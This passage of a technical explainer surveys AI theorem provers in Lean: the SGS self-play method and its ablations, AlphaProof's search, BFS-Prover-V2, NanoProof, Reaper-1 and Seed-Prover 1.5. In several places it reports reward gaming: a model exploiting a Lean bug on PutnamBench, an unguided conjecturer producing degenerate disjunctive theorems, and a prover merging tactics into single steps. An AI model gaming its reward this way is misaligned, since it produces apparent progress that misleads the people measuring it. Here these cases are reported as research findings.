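R_guide = max( 0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy) )
```

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. The table works through four possible theorems, assuming that none is among the easiest 30%.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | R_solve | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 | 1.75 |
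| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The reward is the product of these factors, so a hard theorem with a convoluted conclusion still scores low, as does an impossible theorem that looks relevant. A program then rescales each round's rewards to run from 0 to 1.

The rubric is more lenient about relevance. An unrelated theorem with a relevance of 1 still scores 4 out of 8 if its conclusion is simple and it has no redundant assumptions.

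The self-guidance also involved human input. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the generated problems, and changed the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

### A long run on 3,323 problems

The target problems came from Goedel-Pset-v1, the problem set used to train the first Goedel-Prover. Bailey and colleagues removed statements that the STP prover solved in more than four of eight attempts. They then had the 72B Kimina-Prover Preview attempt each remaining statement and its negation, again eight times, and dropped the statement if Kimina proved it more than twice or proved its negation at least once. They sampled 5,000 of the remaining statements and removed those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, which left 3,323.

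In every round the solver made eight attempts at each target and at each new theorem. The main run went through the targets more than 230 times and generated about 8 million outputs. It used Lean 4.15, which does not have the bug that the same 7B model had exploited on PutnamBench. Proofs containing the `try` tactic earned no reward, because the solver often got stuck in infinite loops when using it.

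The solver trained only on correct proofs of problems it had solved in at most half of its attempts, a rule Bailey and colleagues call REINFORCE½. To choose a reinforcement learning baseline for SGS, they compared this rule with expert iteration and CISPO, a relative of GRPO, using only the original problems and tuning the learning rate for each method. REINFORCE½ did slightly better than expert iteration and clearly better than CISPO, so they used it as the baseline.

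### Fitting a curve to the solve rate

To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted this curve to its cumulative solve rate:

```
R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ )
```

- C is the number of outputs generated so far, which stands in for compute.
- R(C) is the cumulative solve rate at that point.
- R₀ is the solve rate at the start.
- A is the asymptote, the rate that the curve approaches but never reaches.
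- C_mid is the midpoint, the amount of compute that gives half of the possible gain from R₀ to A.
- B is the steepness, which controls how quickly the curve approaches A.

The share of the possible gain achieved depends only on B and on how far C is past the midpoint.

| Compute | B = 0.5 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × C_mid | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 × C_mid | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

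If a prover starts at 50%, its asymptote is 70% and B is 1, it reaches 60% at the midpoint, 68.2% with ten times that compute and 69.8% with a hundred times. The last tenfold increase adds only 1.6 points.

The fit leaves out the first 100,000 outputs because the rapid early gains distorted the rest of the curve. To test how much the result depended on the data, Bailey and colleagues removed the last 30% of the SGS run, which lowered the estimated asymptote by 1.6%. They also fitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data and got asymptotes with a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they advise caution about differences smaller than that.

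Both tests reuse data from a single run, so they do not show how much the asymptote would vary between training runs. Neighbouring points on a cumulative curve are also nearly the same, so random halves of the data agree more than separate runs would. More fundamentally, this formula always levels off. The fit can estimate where that happens if the curve has the assumed shape, but it cannot show that learning will stop there.

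### How SGS compared

The fitted asymptote for SGS was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than for reinforcement learning alone. They probably mean 7 percentage points, which would put the baseline's asymptote at about 60%, just above the 59.5% (1,977 problems) it had solved after 4 million outputs. A relative difference of 7% would put it at nearly 63%.

The observed results also favour SGS. SGS passed the baseline's estimated asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds, while the baseline's 4 million outputs correspond to about 150 rounds. It also overtook STP, run with its original code, after about a million outputs.

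After 8 million outputs, SGS had solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the baseline never solved in about 1,200 attempts at each. This comparison favours SGS because the baseline scores zero on these problems by definition. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably solve some of them by chance. SGS also had more attempts at each problem, about 1,840 by the end.

After 6.3 million outputs, the 7B model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671B model could with four attempts at each. This comparison helps gauge how hard the problems were, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better prover. The small model had trained on these problems for about 200 rounds, with eight attempts at each problem per round, and a single success was enough to count a problem as solved. The large model would also have solved more with more attempts.

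The new theorems seem to have become more useful as the solver approached each solution. Bailey and colleagues took the last 300 targets that SGS solved and divided the rounds before each solution into ten equal periods. The share of rounds in which the target's new theorem was suitable for training rose from period to period. This pattern would be expected if the theorems were stepping stones, but a similar one could also arise if the solver was improving for other reasons.

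### Why self-play levels off

Bailey and colleagues also ran SGS with different parts removed or changed.

| Version | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | – | Asymptote of 67.1% |
| No guide | The conjecturer's reward depends only on difficulty | Asymptote of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | The conjecturer does not train | Worse than no guide, better than the baseline |
| No targets | The conjecturer does not see unsolved problems, and there is no guide | No better than the baseline |
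| CISPO solver | The solver trains with CISPO | Same asymptote as CISPO alone |

LukeBailey181's code repository for *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* has a separate script for each version, all of which can run on one machine with eight H200 GPUs.

Without the guide, the conjecturer's theorems became degenerate. At about 4 million outputs it began to produce many more solvable problems, but most had long conclusions made of several claims joined by "or". The share of such conclusions rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% in the target problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. This invented example has the same form:

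```
theorem degenerate (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 1) :
    a^2 + b^2 ≥ 1/2 ∨ a^3 > 5*b ∨ (a*b = 7 ∧ a < b) := by sorry
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", so proving any one claim is enough. The first claim is always true and the others are distractions. A solver that sometimes picks the wrong claim succeeds in only some of its attempts, which is what R_solve rewards. But learning to pick the right one does little to help it prove the target.

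The solver got more training data from these problems than from full SGS, but it solved fewer targets. The number of solvable new problems is therefore a poor measure of progress. A shorter experiment could have missed the collapse, which became obvious only after millions of outputs.

With the guide, the theorems stayed close to the targets in length and form, partly because the rubric penalises conclusions with many alternatives. The solve rate is a more independent test, and it stayed higher for SGS than for the version without a guide throughout training. But their asymptotes differ by only 1.6 points, or about 53 problems, and removing the end of the SGS data changed its asymptote by a similar amount.

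The guide also accounts for only a small part of the total gain. If the baseline levels off at about 60%, training a conjecturer on unsolved targets without a guide still raises that by more than five points. The version without targets also produced many difficult problems, but they didn't help the solver. *GASP*, which applies self-play to coding problems, also argues that hard problems are not always informative, and it uses difficult real questions as goals for the problem writer.

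Freezing the conjecturer prevents it from learning to exploit the reward. But as the solver improved, fewer of the frozen conjecturer's new theorems were hard enough to train on, and SGS gradually became ordinary reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses a fixed problem generator when it trains on a single hard problem.

### Entropy collapse

Self-play can also fail because of the solver. With CISPO, the solver underwent entropy collapse. This makes repeated attempts nearly identical, so its eight attempts at a problem tend to all succeed or all fail.

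If the solver proves a theorem 25% of the time, eight independent attempts have about a 90% chance of including both successes and failures, so the conjecturer can learn that the difficulty is right. If the attempts are identical, they all succeed or all fail. R_solve is 0 in both cases, so the conjecturer earns nothing for the theorem.

In the CISPO run, this left the conjecturer with almost no reward to learn from, so it could not produce the intermediate-difficulty problems the solver needed. Adding a conjecturer and a guide therefore left the asymptote essentially unchanged.

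With REINFORCE½, the solver's variety declined slowly when it trained only on the original problems, but remained stable in SGS. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the stream of new problems helped preserve this variety, and that the variety made the conjecturer's task easier. They do not rule out CISPO or similar methods, but think these would need something extra to preserve variety, such as a reward for it or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

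### What longer runs might need

The SGS experiments cover one 7B model and one set of problems, and they don't test whether the model got better at proving theorems it hadn't trained on. STP's gains on MiniF2F and ProofNet suggest that self-play can help with other theorems, but SGS trained for many more rounds on a much smaller set, so more of what its model learned may be specific to those problems.

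The asymptote also depends on how many targets are provable. At 67.1%, about 1,090 targets would remain unsolved. Some of these may be false, because GPT-5 mini removed only the statements it judged unprovable and kept those it was unsure about. In that case, SGS would be closer to solving every provable target than the 67.1% figure implies.

Bailey and colleagues expect larger models to do better by writing better problems, but have not tested this. They also doubt that a fixed guide will be enough for the hardest targets, because the kinds of problems that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest, as one possibility, training the guide to favour theorems that were soon followed by a solution to the target.

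In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study when self-play could keep growing. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network and link two theorems if every prover under consideration has nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves at random from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on what the conjecturer finds.

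They prove that the number of theorems the prover can handle grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the network is well enough connected and training works reliably on each new batch. For a simple random walk, the connection condition is that some constant κ satisfies

```
κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)
```

for every finite group of theorems A. Here |∂A| is the number of links leaving the group, and deg(A) adds up the number of links at each theorem in it. In other words, a group must always have enough routes out, however large it becomes.

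A network in which every theorem branches to two new ones meets this condition, but a single line of theorems does not, because a stretch of any length has only two links leading out. A conjecturer that starts at one theorem on the line can reach at most 2t + 1 theorems in t steps. Nobody knows which of these networks real mathematics resembles more.

Exponential growth would not necessarily be useful either, since a prover could learn endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore also consider how many theorems lie within a few steps of those the prover can already prove. This number may be much smaller for a prover whose theorems are clustered together than for one that can prove equally many theorems spread across the network. Chen and Li's improved conjecturer favours neighbours from which random walks lead to different parts of the network. This rule would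 reward a problem for leading to new parts of the network, whereas STP and SGS judge whether it resembles the targets or is clearly stated.

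## AlphaProof and proof search

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, uses proof search to build each proof one tactic at a time, whereas the self-play provers STP and SGS write whole proofs in one pass. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together became the first AI to reach medal standard on a set of International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method in *Nature* sixteen months later.

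AlphaProof needed enormous compute, both for training and for each hard problem. BFS-Prover-V2 later did well with a simpler search, and NanoProof copied AlphaProof's design using a tiny fraction of the compute.

### A tree of goals

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. For any goal, it proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program requests six tactics at a time and can continue from any that Lean accepts.

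When a tactic leaves several independent goals, AlphaProof gives each its own branch. It needs only one successful tactic at each goal, but it must then prove every goal that tactic leaves. Suppose induction leaves a base case about 2 steps from a proof and another case about 9 steps away. AlphaProof counts steps along the longest branch, so it treats the theorem as about 9 steps from a proof and concentrates on the harder case. Many other step-by-step provers treat the list of open goals as a single state, so they usually have to finish one goal before starting the next.

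Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the rule for choosing a branch in their own small prover, which follows AlphaProof's search and uses most of the same settings. Among the tactics it has already tried at a goal, the program follows the one with the highest value of

```
γᴸ + c · P · √N / (1 + n)
```

Here L is the estimated number of steps left after the tactic, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the program has followed it, and N is the number of visits to the goal. γ is 0.99, and c grows slowly with N.

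After 100 visits, c is about 0.03. Suppose the network gave one tactic a probability of 0.6, but after 80 visits to that branch the proof still looks 12 steps away. That tactic scores about 0.89. Suppose the network gave another tactic a probability of only 0.05, but after 19 visits the proof looks 5 steps away. That tactic scores about 0.95, so the program follows it despite its lower probability.

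The right tactic may not be among the first six, so the program requests another batch once it has visited a goal often enough. This takes about 2,150 visits with AlphaProof's settings and about 46 with NanoProof's.

### Choosing problems near the limit

AlphaProof trained on machine-translated problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of the Gemini language model translated about a million informal problems into Lean. A Nature Asia press release (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million, about 80 for each informal problem.

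Like the first DeepSeek-Prover, AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and it devotes half of its attempts to disproofs. It trains on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, along with some steps from Mathlib.

A program known as the matchmaker decides which statement to attempt next. The settings in the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper give each statement a weight:

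- A new statement, or one that AlphaProof proves only some of the time, has a weight of 1.
- A statement still undecided after 8 attempts has a weight of 0.1.
- A statement that AlphaProof has proved 12 times in a row has a weight of 0.001.
- A disproved statement has a weight of 0.

If a set of one million statements had 100,000 that AlphaProof sometimes proves, 100,000 that it has never decided and 800,000 that it always proves, about 90% of attempts would go to the statements it sometimes proves, 9% to the undecided ones and less than 1% to those it always proves.

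The matchmaker also gives harder problems longer searches. The budget starts at 250 simulations (passes through the search tree) and grows by 17% after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures. Undecided problems therefore come up less often but get more compute each time. Filters such as Goedel-Prover-V2's instead drop a problem if all eight attempts fail.

Kripner and Straka, who collected the published compute figures, report that AlphaProof's reinforcement learning took 80,000 TPU-days and translating the problems took 100,000. A TPU-day is one day's use of one of Google's AI chips.

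### Training on a single problem

If ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can continue learning on the problem itself. This is test-time reinforcement learning:

1. A language model writes variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions.
2. The prover attempts the variants and the original. Each starts with a budget of 125 simulations, which doubles after every failure.
3. The network trains on the proofs it finds. A quarter of the training data comes from Mathlib and the main training run, which should help it keep its general skills.
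4. The loop repeats until the prover solves the original or the budget runs out.

The number of variants can reach millions. This invented example shows how one of them might help.

```
theorem variant (x y z : ℝ) :
    x*y + y*z + z*x ≤ x^2 + y^2 + z^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y), sq_nonneg (y - z), sq_nonneg (z - x)]

theorem target (a b c : ℝ) :
    a*b*c*(a + b + c) ≤ a^4 + b^4 + c^4 := by
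  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a^2 - b^2), sq_nonneg (b^2 - c^2),
    sq_nonneg (c^2 - a^2), sq_nonneg (a*b - b*c),
    sq_nonneg (b*c - c*a), sq_nonneg (c*a - a*b)]
```

Both proofs give the tactic `nlinarith` a list of squares, which can't be negative. The variant needs three simple squares, which a prover could find by chance. Training on that proof makes the prover more likely to propose lists of squared differences, so it can more easily find the six squares that prove the target.

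AlphaProof learns from the problem variants it can solve, while the lemmas in Numina and Kimi's later test-time system can also be used in the final proof. The model that writes the variants is not trained, as in Bailey and colleagues' test with a frozen conjecturer.

### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of the three was the hardest problem that year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The two systems together earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

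The conditions differed from those for human contestants. People translated the problems into Lean. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Four of the problems also required finding an answer, such as all functions with some property, before there was anything to prove. A user in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025) quoted the paper's explanation that Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, including the correct one for all four problems. AlphaProof solved only three problems, so a correct answer was not always enough for it to find a proof.

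### What longer runs achieved

The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved at four budgets, on past olympiad problems and on a test set from PutnamBench. The two smaller budgets cover only search, and the two larger ones include training on variants.

| Compute per problem | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam algebra | Putnam analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
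| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 26.9% | 40.1% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 48.7% | 51.8% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 61.5% | 64.3% |

AlphaProof was still improving at the largest compute budget. The last tenfold increase added about 5 points in IMO algebra and number theory and more than 12 in both Putnam subjects. Combinatorics remained difficult at every budget, and AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 olympiad.

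Training on variants seems to have helped most where ordinary search had slowed. On Putnam analysis problems, a 360-fold increase in search added only 2.9 points, while a further hundredfold increase in budget, with training on variants, added 8.8. On IMO number theory problems, the same two steps added 22.7 and 9.0 points. Because the budget and the method changed together, the effect of the training can't be separated from that of the larger budget.

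The largest compute budget is hard to justify for routine use. At 500 TPU-days per problem, running it on 160 problems takes as much compute as AlphaProof's entire reinforcement learning stage.

### BFS-Prover-V2's simpler search

ByteDance's step-by-step provers use best-first search, without a network to estimate how much of a proof remains. The search always extends the unfinished proof whose tactics have the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length. *BFS-Prover* (2025), which describes the first version, reports that the prover's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches.

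Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, trained the second version by expert iteration on about 3 million formal statements, with about 10 million searches per round. Training on every successful tactic soon stopped helping, so they made two changes.

They first filtered individual tactics instead of whole problems. For each tactic in a successful proof, they calculated the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it. A tactic with a probability of 95% scores 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. They trained on the middle of the range and discarded both extremes, because the model could already produce the most probable tactics and the least probable were rarely insightful. The least probable often consisted of a powerful tactic with a long list of unnecessary arguments.

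The unlikeliness reward from He and colleagues does almost the opposite, favouring improbable proofs. The two ideas may be compatible, since a rare proof can consist of tactics that are each only moderately unusual. But Xin and colleagues report no run without their filter, so the filter's effect is uncertain.

The other change was to retrain the prover from scratch whenever progress stopped:

1. The current prover solves all the earlier problems again, often with shorter proofs.
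2. A stricter version of the filter removes most of the easy or odd tactics from these proofs.
3. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the remaining data, which replaces the old training set.
4. Expert iteration resumes with the new model.

The MiniF2F score dropped after each retraining, then recovered and passed its previous peak. Xin and colleagues think the old model had settled into a narrow style of proof and that starting afresh restored variety in its proofs. But retraining also changed the data, the filter and the learning rate, and they ran no control in which an old model kept training for the same number of rounds. The first Goedel-Prover restarted from its base model in every round and still improved only slowly on a fixed problem set.

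The 7B model solved 82.4% of MiniF2F's test problems, compared with 73.0% for the first version. A 32B model solved 86.1%. These scores count every problem solved in any of the team's searches, with no fixed budget. The 32B model also solved 41.4% of ProofNet, about eight more problems than the 671B DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

### Adding a planner

Adding a planning model helped the 32B prover solve 22 more MiniF2F problems, raising its score to 95.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a list of subgoals, and several copies of the prover worked on the same subgoal until one proved it. That subgoal then became an assumption for the rest of the proof. If the provers got stuck, Gemini used the list of subgoals proved so far to write a new plan, often breaking the difficult subgoal into smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3 did not revise its sketches for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in this way.

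This gain doesn't show how much search alone can achieve, because Gemini is a much more capable general-purpose model than the prover, and the planner also gave the system more opportunities to search.

Feedback after each step can make proofs much shorter. In one MiniF2F problem, f(n) is defined as n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and as f(f(n + 5)) otherwise, and the goal is to prove that f(84) = 997. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 calculated value after value in more than 2,000 lines, while BFS-Prover-V2 used a single tactic, `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which applies the two rules repeatedly.

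### NanoProof's small budget

Kripner and Straka built NanoProof so that other groups could reproduce an AlphaProof-style system. They trained a 1-billion-parameter network from scratch on 10 billion tokens of maths and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They used about 97,000 machine-translated problems for reinforcement learning.

Supervised training took 16 hours on four GPUs, and reinforcement learning took 45 hours on another four. At the end of training, three separate runs averaged 51.3% on MiniF2F's validation half and differed by less than half a percentage point. The best run scored 50.8% on the test half with 16 attempts per problem.

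The table shows Kripner and Straka's estimates of compute relative to NanoProof's total. ABEL and HyperTree Proof Search are earlier provers that also search independent goals separately.

| System | Relative compute | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 1 | Training and final test |
| ABEL | 7 | Training |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 90 | Training |
| BFS-Prover, 7B | At least 2,000 | Only the base model's original training |
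| AlphaProof | 63,000 | Translation, training and 500 TPU-days for each of 244 problems |

The AlphaProof figure includes translation, while NanoProof used problems that another team had already translated. The AlphaProof figure also assumes the largest possible budget for every test problem. The ratio for the reinforcement learning stages alone is still about 25,000.

NanoProof is much weaker than AlphaProof, and Kripner and Straka say it cannot handle olympiad or Putnam problems. Its score is also close to what search can achieve without a neural network. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) describes ViaLean, which relies on Lean's built-in tactics and hand-written search rules. ViaLean solved 122 of the 244 test problems in one attempt each, two fewer than NanoProof.

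### Which parts of NanoProof helped

Kripner and Straka had enough compute to test only one of their additions to the search. Duplicate tactic proposals from the network reduced the number of options at 32% of nodes. Limiting how many proposals could begin with the same token raised the validation score by 2.0 points. They measured this gain with only 16 simulations per search, where each wasted proposal matters most.

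They report how often each of the other additions had an effect, but not how much it changed the score. One rule, which rejects a tactic if it leads back to an earlier goal on the same branch, removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics. A separate program deletes unnecessary steps from proofs before they enter the training data. It shortened 59% of proofs with more than one step, and cut a proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) from 30 tactics to three. Extra training on Lean code from GitHub made no noticeable difference.

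### A stronger small prover

Wang and colleagues' prover, Reaper-1, better shows what a small model can do with this kind of search. It has 1.7 billion parameters and starts from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Its reinforcement learning took 60 GPU-days, about 4,000 times less compute than AlphaProof's, by Kripner and Straka's conversion rates. It solved 79.9% of MiniF2F with 32 searches per problem.

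Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 152 test problems with 32 searches of up to 8,192 simulations each. After four rounds, it solved 191, gaining 40 problems and losing one. The original model already had a large search budget, so reinforcement learning did much more than improve its first attempts. Progress then slowed, and a fifth stage with larger searches and smaller batches of problems added four more.

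Extra search helped the finished model very little. It solved 188 problems with 512 simulations per search and 195 with 8,192. Without its estimates of the remaining proof length, it solved only two fewer problems, which suggests that BFS-Prover-V2 may not lose much by omitting them. But Wang and colleagues trained their model with these estimates, and a model trained without them might have performed differently.

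Reinforcement learning also led the prover to write proofs with fewer, longer steps. On problems that the model could solve at every stage, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, but the typical step became more than three times as long. The prover had learned to combine several tactics into one, since training counted this as a single step however long it took to run. In the last stage, the number of tactics Lean ran fell by 67%, but its total running time fell by only 25%.

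### Small models with search or large language models?

Kripner and Straka leave open whether a small model with search can match a large language model at equal compute. Few experiments test this directly. According to *h1* (2026), researchers very rarely compare provers using the same compute per problem.

Reaper-1, which searches for proofs, performs about as well as a model of the same size that writes whole proofs. Wang and colleagues list Kimina's 1.7B whole-proof model at 76.6% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, 3.3 points below Reaper-1. But Reaper-1 also uses a separate 8B model to find relevant theorems in Mathlib, and its score fell to 75.8% when Wang and colleagues replaced that model with a rule-based tool. On PutnamBench, the full system solved 21 problems, compared with 25 for the 8B Goedel-Prover-V2. Equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal compute, because each of Reaper-1's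 32 attempts is an entire search. Its MiniF2F test took about 24 GPU-minutes per problem.

At much larger budgets, systems based on language models are well ahead. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that ByteDance's prover solved 87.9% of PutnamBench with 10 GPU-days per problem, compared with 56.1% for AlphaProof with 500 TPU-days. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the PutnamBench leaderboard is dominated by systems that write full proofs and revise them using Lean's messages.

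The answer also depends on whether the comparison includes the compute used to train the underlying language model. Before any Lean-specific training, the 7B model behind BFS-Prover had already taken about 2,000 times as much compute as NanoProof. A group starting from scratch would need that compute, but most groups can download such a model for free.

The two approaches are also becoming harder to separate. BFS-Prover-V2 relied on a large language model to plan its hardest proofs. On the problems Reaper-1 could solve at every stage, about half of its proofs were a single step long.

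## Seed-Prover 1.5 and training with tools

Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance released in December 2025, checks its work with Lean whenever it has a lemma ready, rather than once per proof or after every tactic. It can also search Mathlib and run Python code, and ByteDance used reinforcement learning to train it when to use each tool. In 2026, Meituan and Mistral also trained provers to use tools.

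### Lemmas as separate theorems

*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's first version, from July 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had put its intermediate claims inside the main proof, whereas Seed-Prover writes them as separate lemmas before the main theorem. The earlier example about x³ + x = 10 would look like this:

```
lemma root (x : ℝ) (h : x^3 + x = 10) : x = 2 := by
  have h1 : (x - 2) * (x^2 + 2*x + 5) = 0 := by linear_combination h
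  rcases mul_eq_zero.mp h1 with hz | hz
  · linarith
  · exfalso
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x + 1)]

theorem small (x : ℝ) (h : x^3 + x = 10) : x^2 = 4 := by
  norm_num [root x h]
```

Lean can check the lemma `root` separately from the rest of the attempt. If the rest fails, a program can store the lemma and offer it to later attempts.

The first Seed-Prover relied on elaborate searches. Its light setting allowed 8 to 16 revisions of each proof and solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems. The medium setting also worked separately on lemmas that the prover had failed to prove, which raised the total to 331. The heavy setting started with about 5,000 conjectures about a problem and spent several days trying to prove or disprove them, collecting the ones it proved.

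Revision saved a lot of compute on at least one olympiad problem. In the light setting, which generates at most about 256 proofs, the system solved a 2022 IMO problem that had taken 8,192 attempts without revision. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that the system earned 30 of 42 points at the 2025 IMO, equivalent to a silver medal.

### How Seed-Prover 1.5 uses its tools

Seed-Prover 1.5 receives a formal statement, sometimes with an informal proof. It reasons in ordinary language and can call three tools, in any order:

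- Lean checks one lemma at a time. The program stores each lemma that passes, so the model can use it later without writing it out again.
- A search tool finds Mathlib theorems and definitions whose meaning is close to a query.
- Python runs numerical experiments and other calculations.

A round ends when Lean accepts the main theorem or when the model reaches 64,000 tokens or 28 tool calls. If it reaches a limit first, the model can summarise what it tried and start another round from the summary. In the main test, it made eight attempts at each problem, with up to eight rounds in each.

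### Reward and choice of problems

ByteDance's researchers fine-tuned the first Seed-Prover on synthetic examples of tool use, then applied reinforcement learning with VAPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing attempts within a group. A complete proof that Lean accepts earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −1. The prover earns nothing extra for proving a lemma or using a tool well.

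The problems came from public collections and from mathematics textbooks, including graduate texts, that the company had formalised. To select them, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model four attempts at each problem, with up to eight rounds per attempt. They dropped problems it proved more than three times, which presumably means on all four attempts, and problems it couldn't prove with any kind of prompt.

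The model could prove some problems only when it had a summary of its earlier failures. Seed-Prover 1.5 kept these problems for training but removed the summary, so the model had to learn to prove in one run what had previously taken it several.

### The training curves

*Seed-Prover 1.5* reports the following changes over more than 1,000 training steps.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on training problems | About 50% | Nearly 90% |
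| Tool calls per attempt | About 15 | About 10 |
| Tokens per attempt | About 28,000 | About 17,000 |

The prover became more accurate while using fewer tokens and tool calls. It also searched Mathlib less often in later stages, which the researchers attribute to the model having learned the theorems it used to look up. The number of searches still varied by subject, averaging about ten per attempt on graduate algebra and only one or two on Putnam problems.

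Late in training, attempts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens still had a negative average reward. Since rewards were either 1 or −1, more than half of these attempts failed. Their length may not be the cause of the failures, because harder problems tend to need longer attempts.

### A nearly exhausted training set

At a success rate of nearly 90%, the model can learn little more from most of the training problems. If the researchers had applied their filter again at the end, even with only one round per attempt, a problem with a 90% success rate would have had a 66% chance of being dropped, compared with 6% for a problem with a 50% success rate.

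The training curve was therefore bound to flatten, even if the model could still improve. The model's scores on 200 PutnamBench problems kept rising along with its training accuracy, both with one round per attempt and with eight. But the best version came from step 1,055 of about 1,200, so the last steps may not have helped.

Harder problems might have allowed training to continue. An obvious source is the problems the starting model couldn't prove, since the finished model can probably prove some of them. The researchers expect that collecting new data with the trained model could improve it further, but they left this for later work.

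The filter kept only training problems that the starting model could already prove in some way, so the rise in training accuracy shows greater reliability, not new abilities. The Putnam results are better evidence of wider improvement, but the researchers did not test whether the starting model could reach the same scores with many more attempts.

### Where the 88% comes from

The trained prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems (54.4%). The full system, which adds an informal prover, a sketch model and much more compute, solved 580 (87.9%). The table also includes FATE-H and FATE-X, two sets of 100 algebra problems at roughly graduate and PhD level. The compute figure for the prover alone comes from ByteDance's announcement of *Seed-Prover 1.5*.

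| System | GPU-days per problem | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.0, medium setting | 18 | 331 | 35 | 9 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 0.4 | 359 | 57 | 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 | 580 | 80 | 33 |

Seed-Prover 1.5 did slightly better on PutnamBench than the old system while using about a forty-fifth of the compute. Its larger gain on FATE-H may come partly from the Mathlib search and the graduate textbooks, but no experiment separates their effects from that of reinforcement learning.

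The full system solved 221 more PutnamBench problems than the prover alone and used 25 times as much compute. The researchers did not run the prover alone for 10 GPU-days per problem, so it is unclear how many of these extra solutions required the sketches.

### Training the sketch model

The sketch model turns an informal proof into a Lean sketch like those DeepSeek-V3 wrote, but with separate lemmas instead of `have` claims. One example is a Putnam problem from 1999, which asks for a proof that a polynomial that is never negative can be written as a sum of squares. The sketch handles the zero polynomial separately and divides the rest into four lemmas:

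1. The polynomial p equals h²q, where q is always positive.
2. The polynomial q is a sum of two squares, f₁² + f₂².
3. It follows that p is also a sum of two squares, (hf₁)² + (hf₂)².
4. A sum of two squares has the form that the theorem requires.

The last two are easy, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first two.

The sketch model's reward is

```
R =  1   if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7
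R = −1   otherwise
```

where N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is Lean's score for the structure of the sketch, and S_NL is a quality score from a language model. Before the quality score, an informal prover checks each lemma. If it finds a false one, S_NL is −1 and the sketch fails. The researchers found this cheaper than disproving lemmas in Lean. Its mistakes can waste compute but cannot produce an invalid final proof, because Lean still checks everything.

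Under the scoring prompt, each sketch gets two marks out of ten, one for how well it follows a good plan and one for how useful its lemmas are. The score is the weighted average of the two marks (40% and 60%), multiplied by the share of lemmas that the main proof uses. A sketch that gets 8 and 9 but uses only four of its five lemmas scores (3.2 + 5.4) × 0.8, or about 6.9 out of 10, just below the threshold. If it used all five, it would score 8.6 and pass.

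The prompt also rules out any sketch that moves the whole theorem into a single lemma with the same conclusion. Lean would accept such a sketch, but the prover would still have to solve a problem as hard as the original.

### Solving a theorem recursively

The three models work together as follows:

1. The informal prover writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. The sketch model turns it into lemmas and a main proof.
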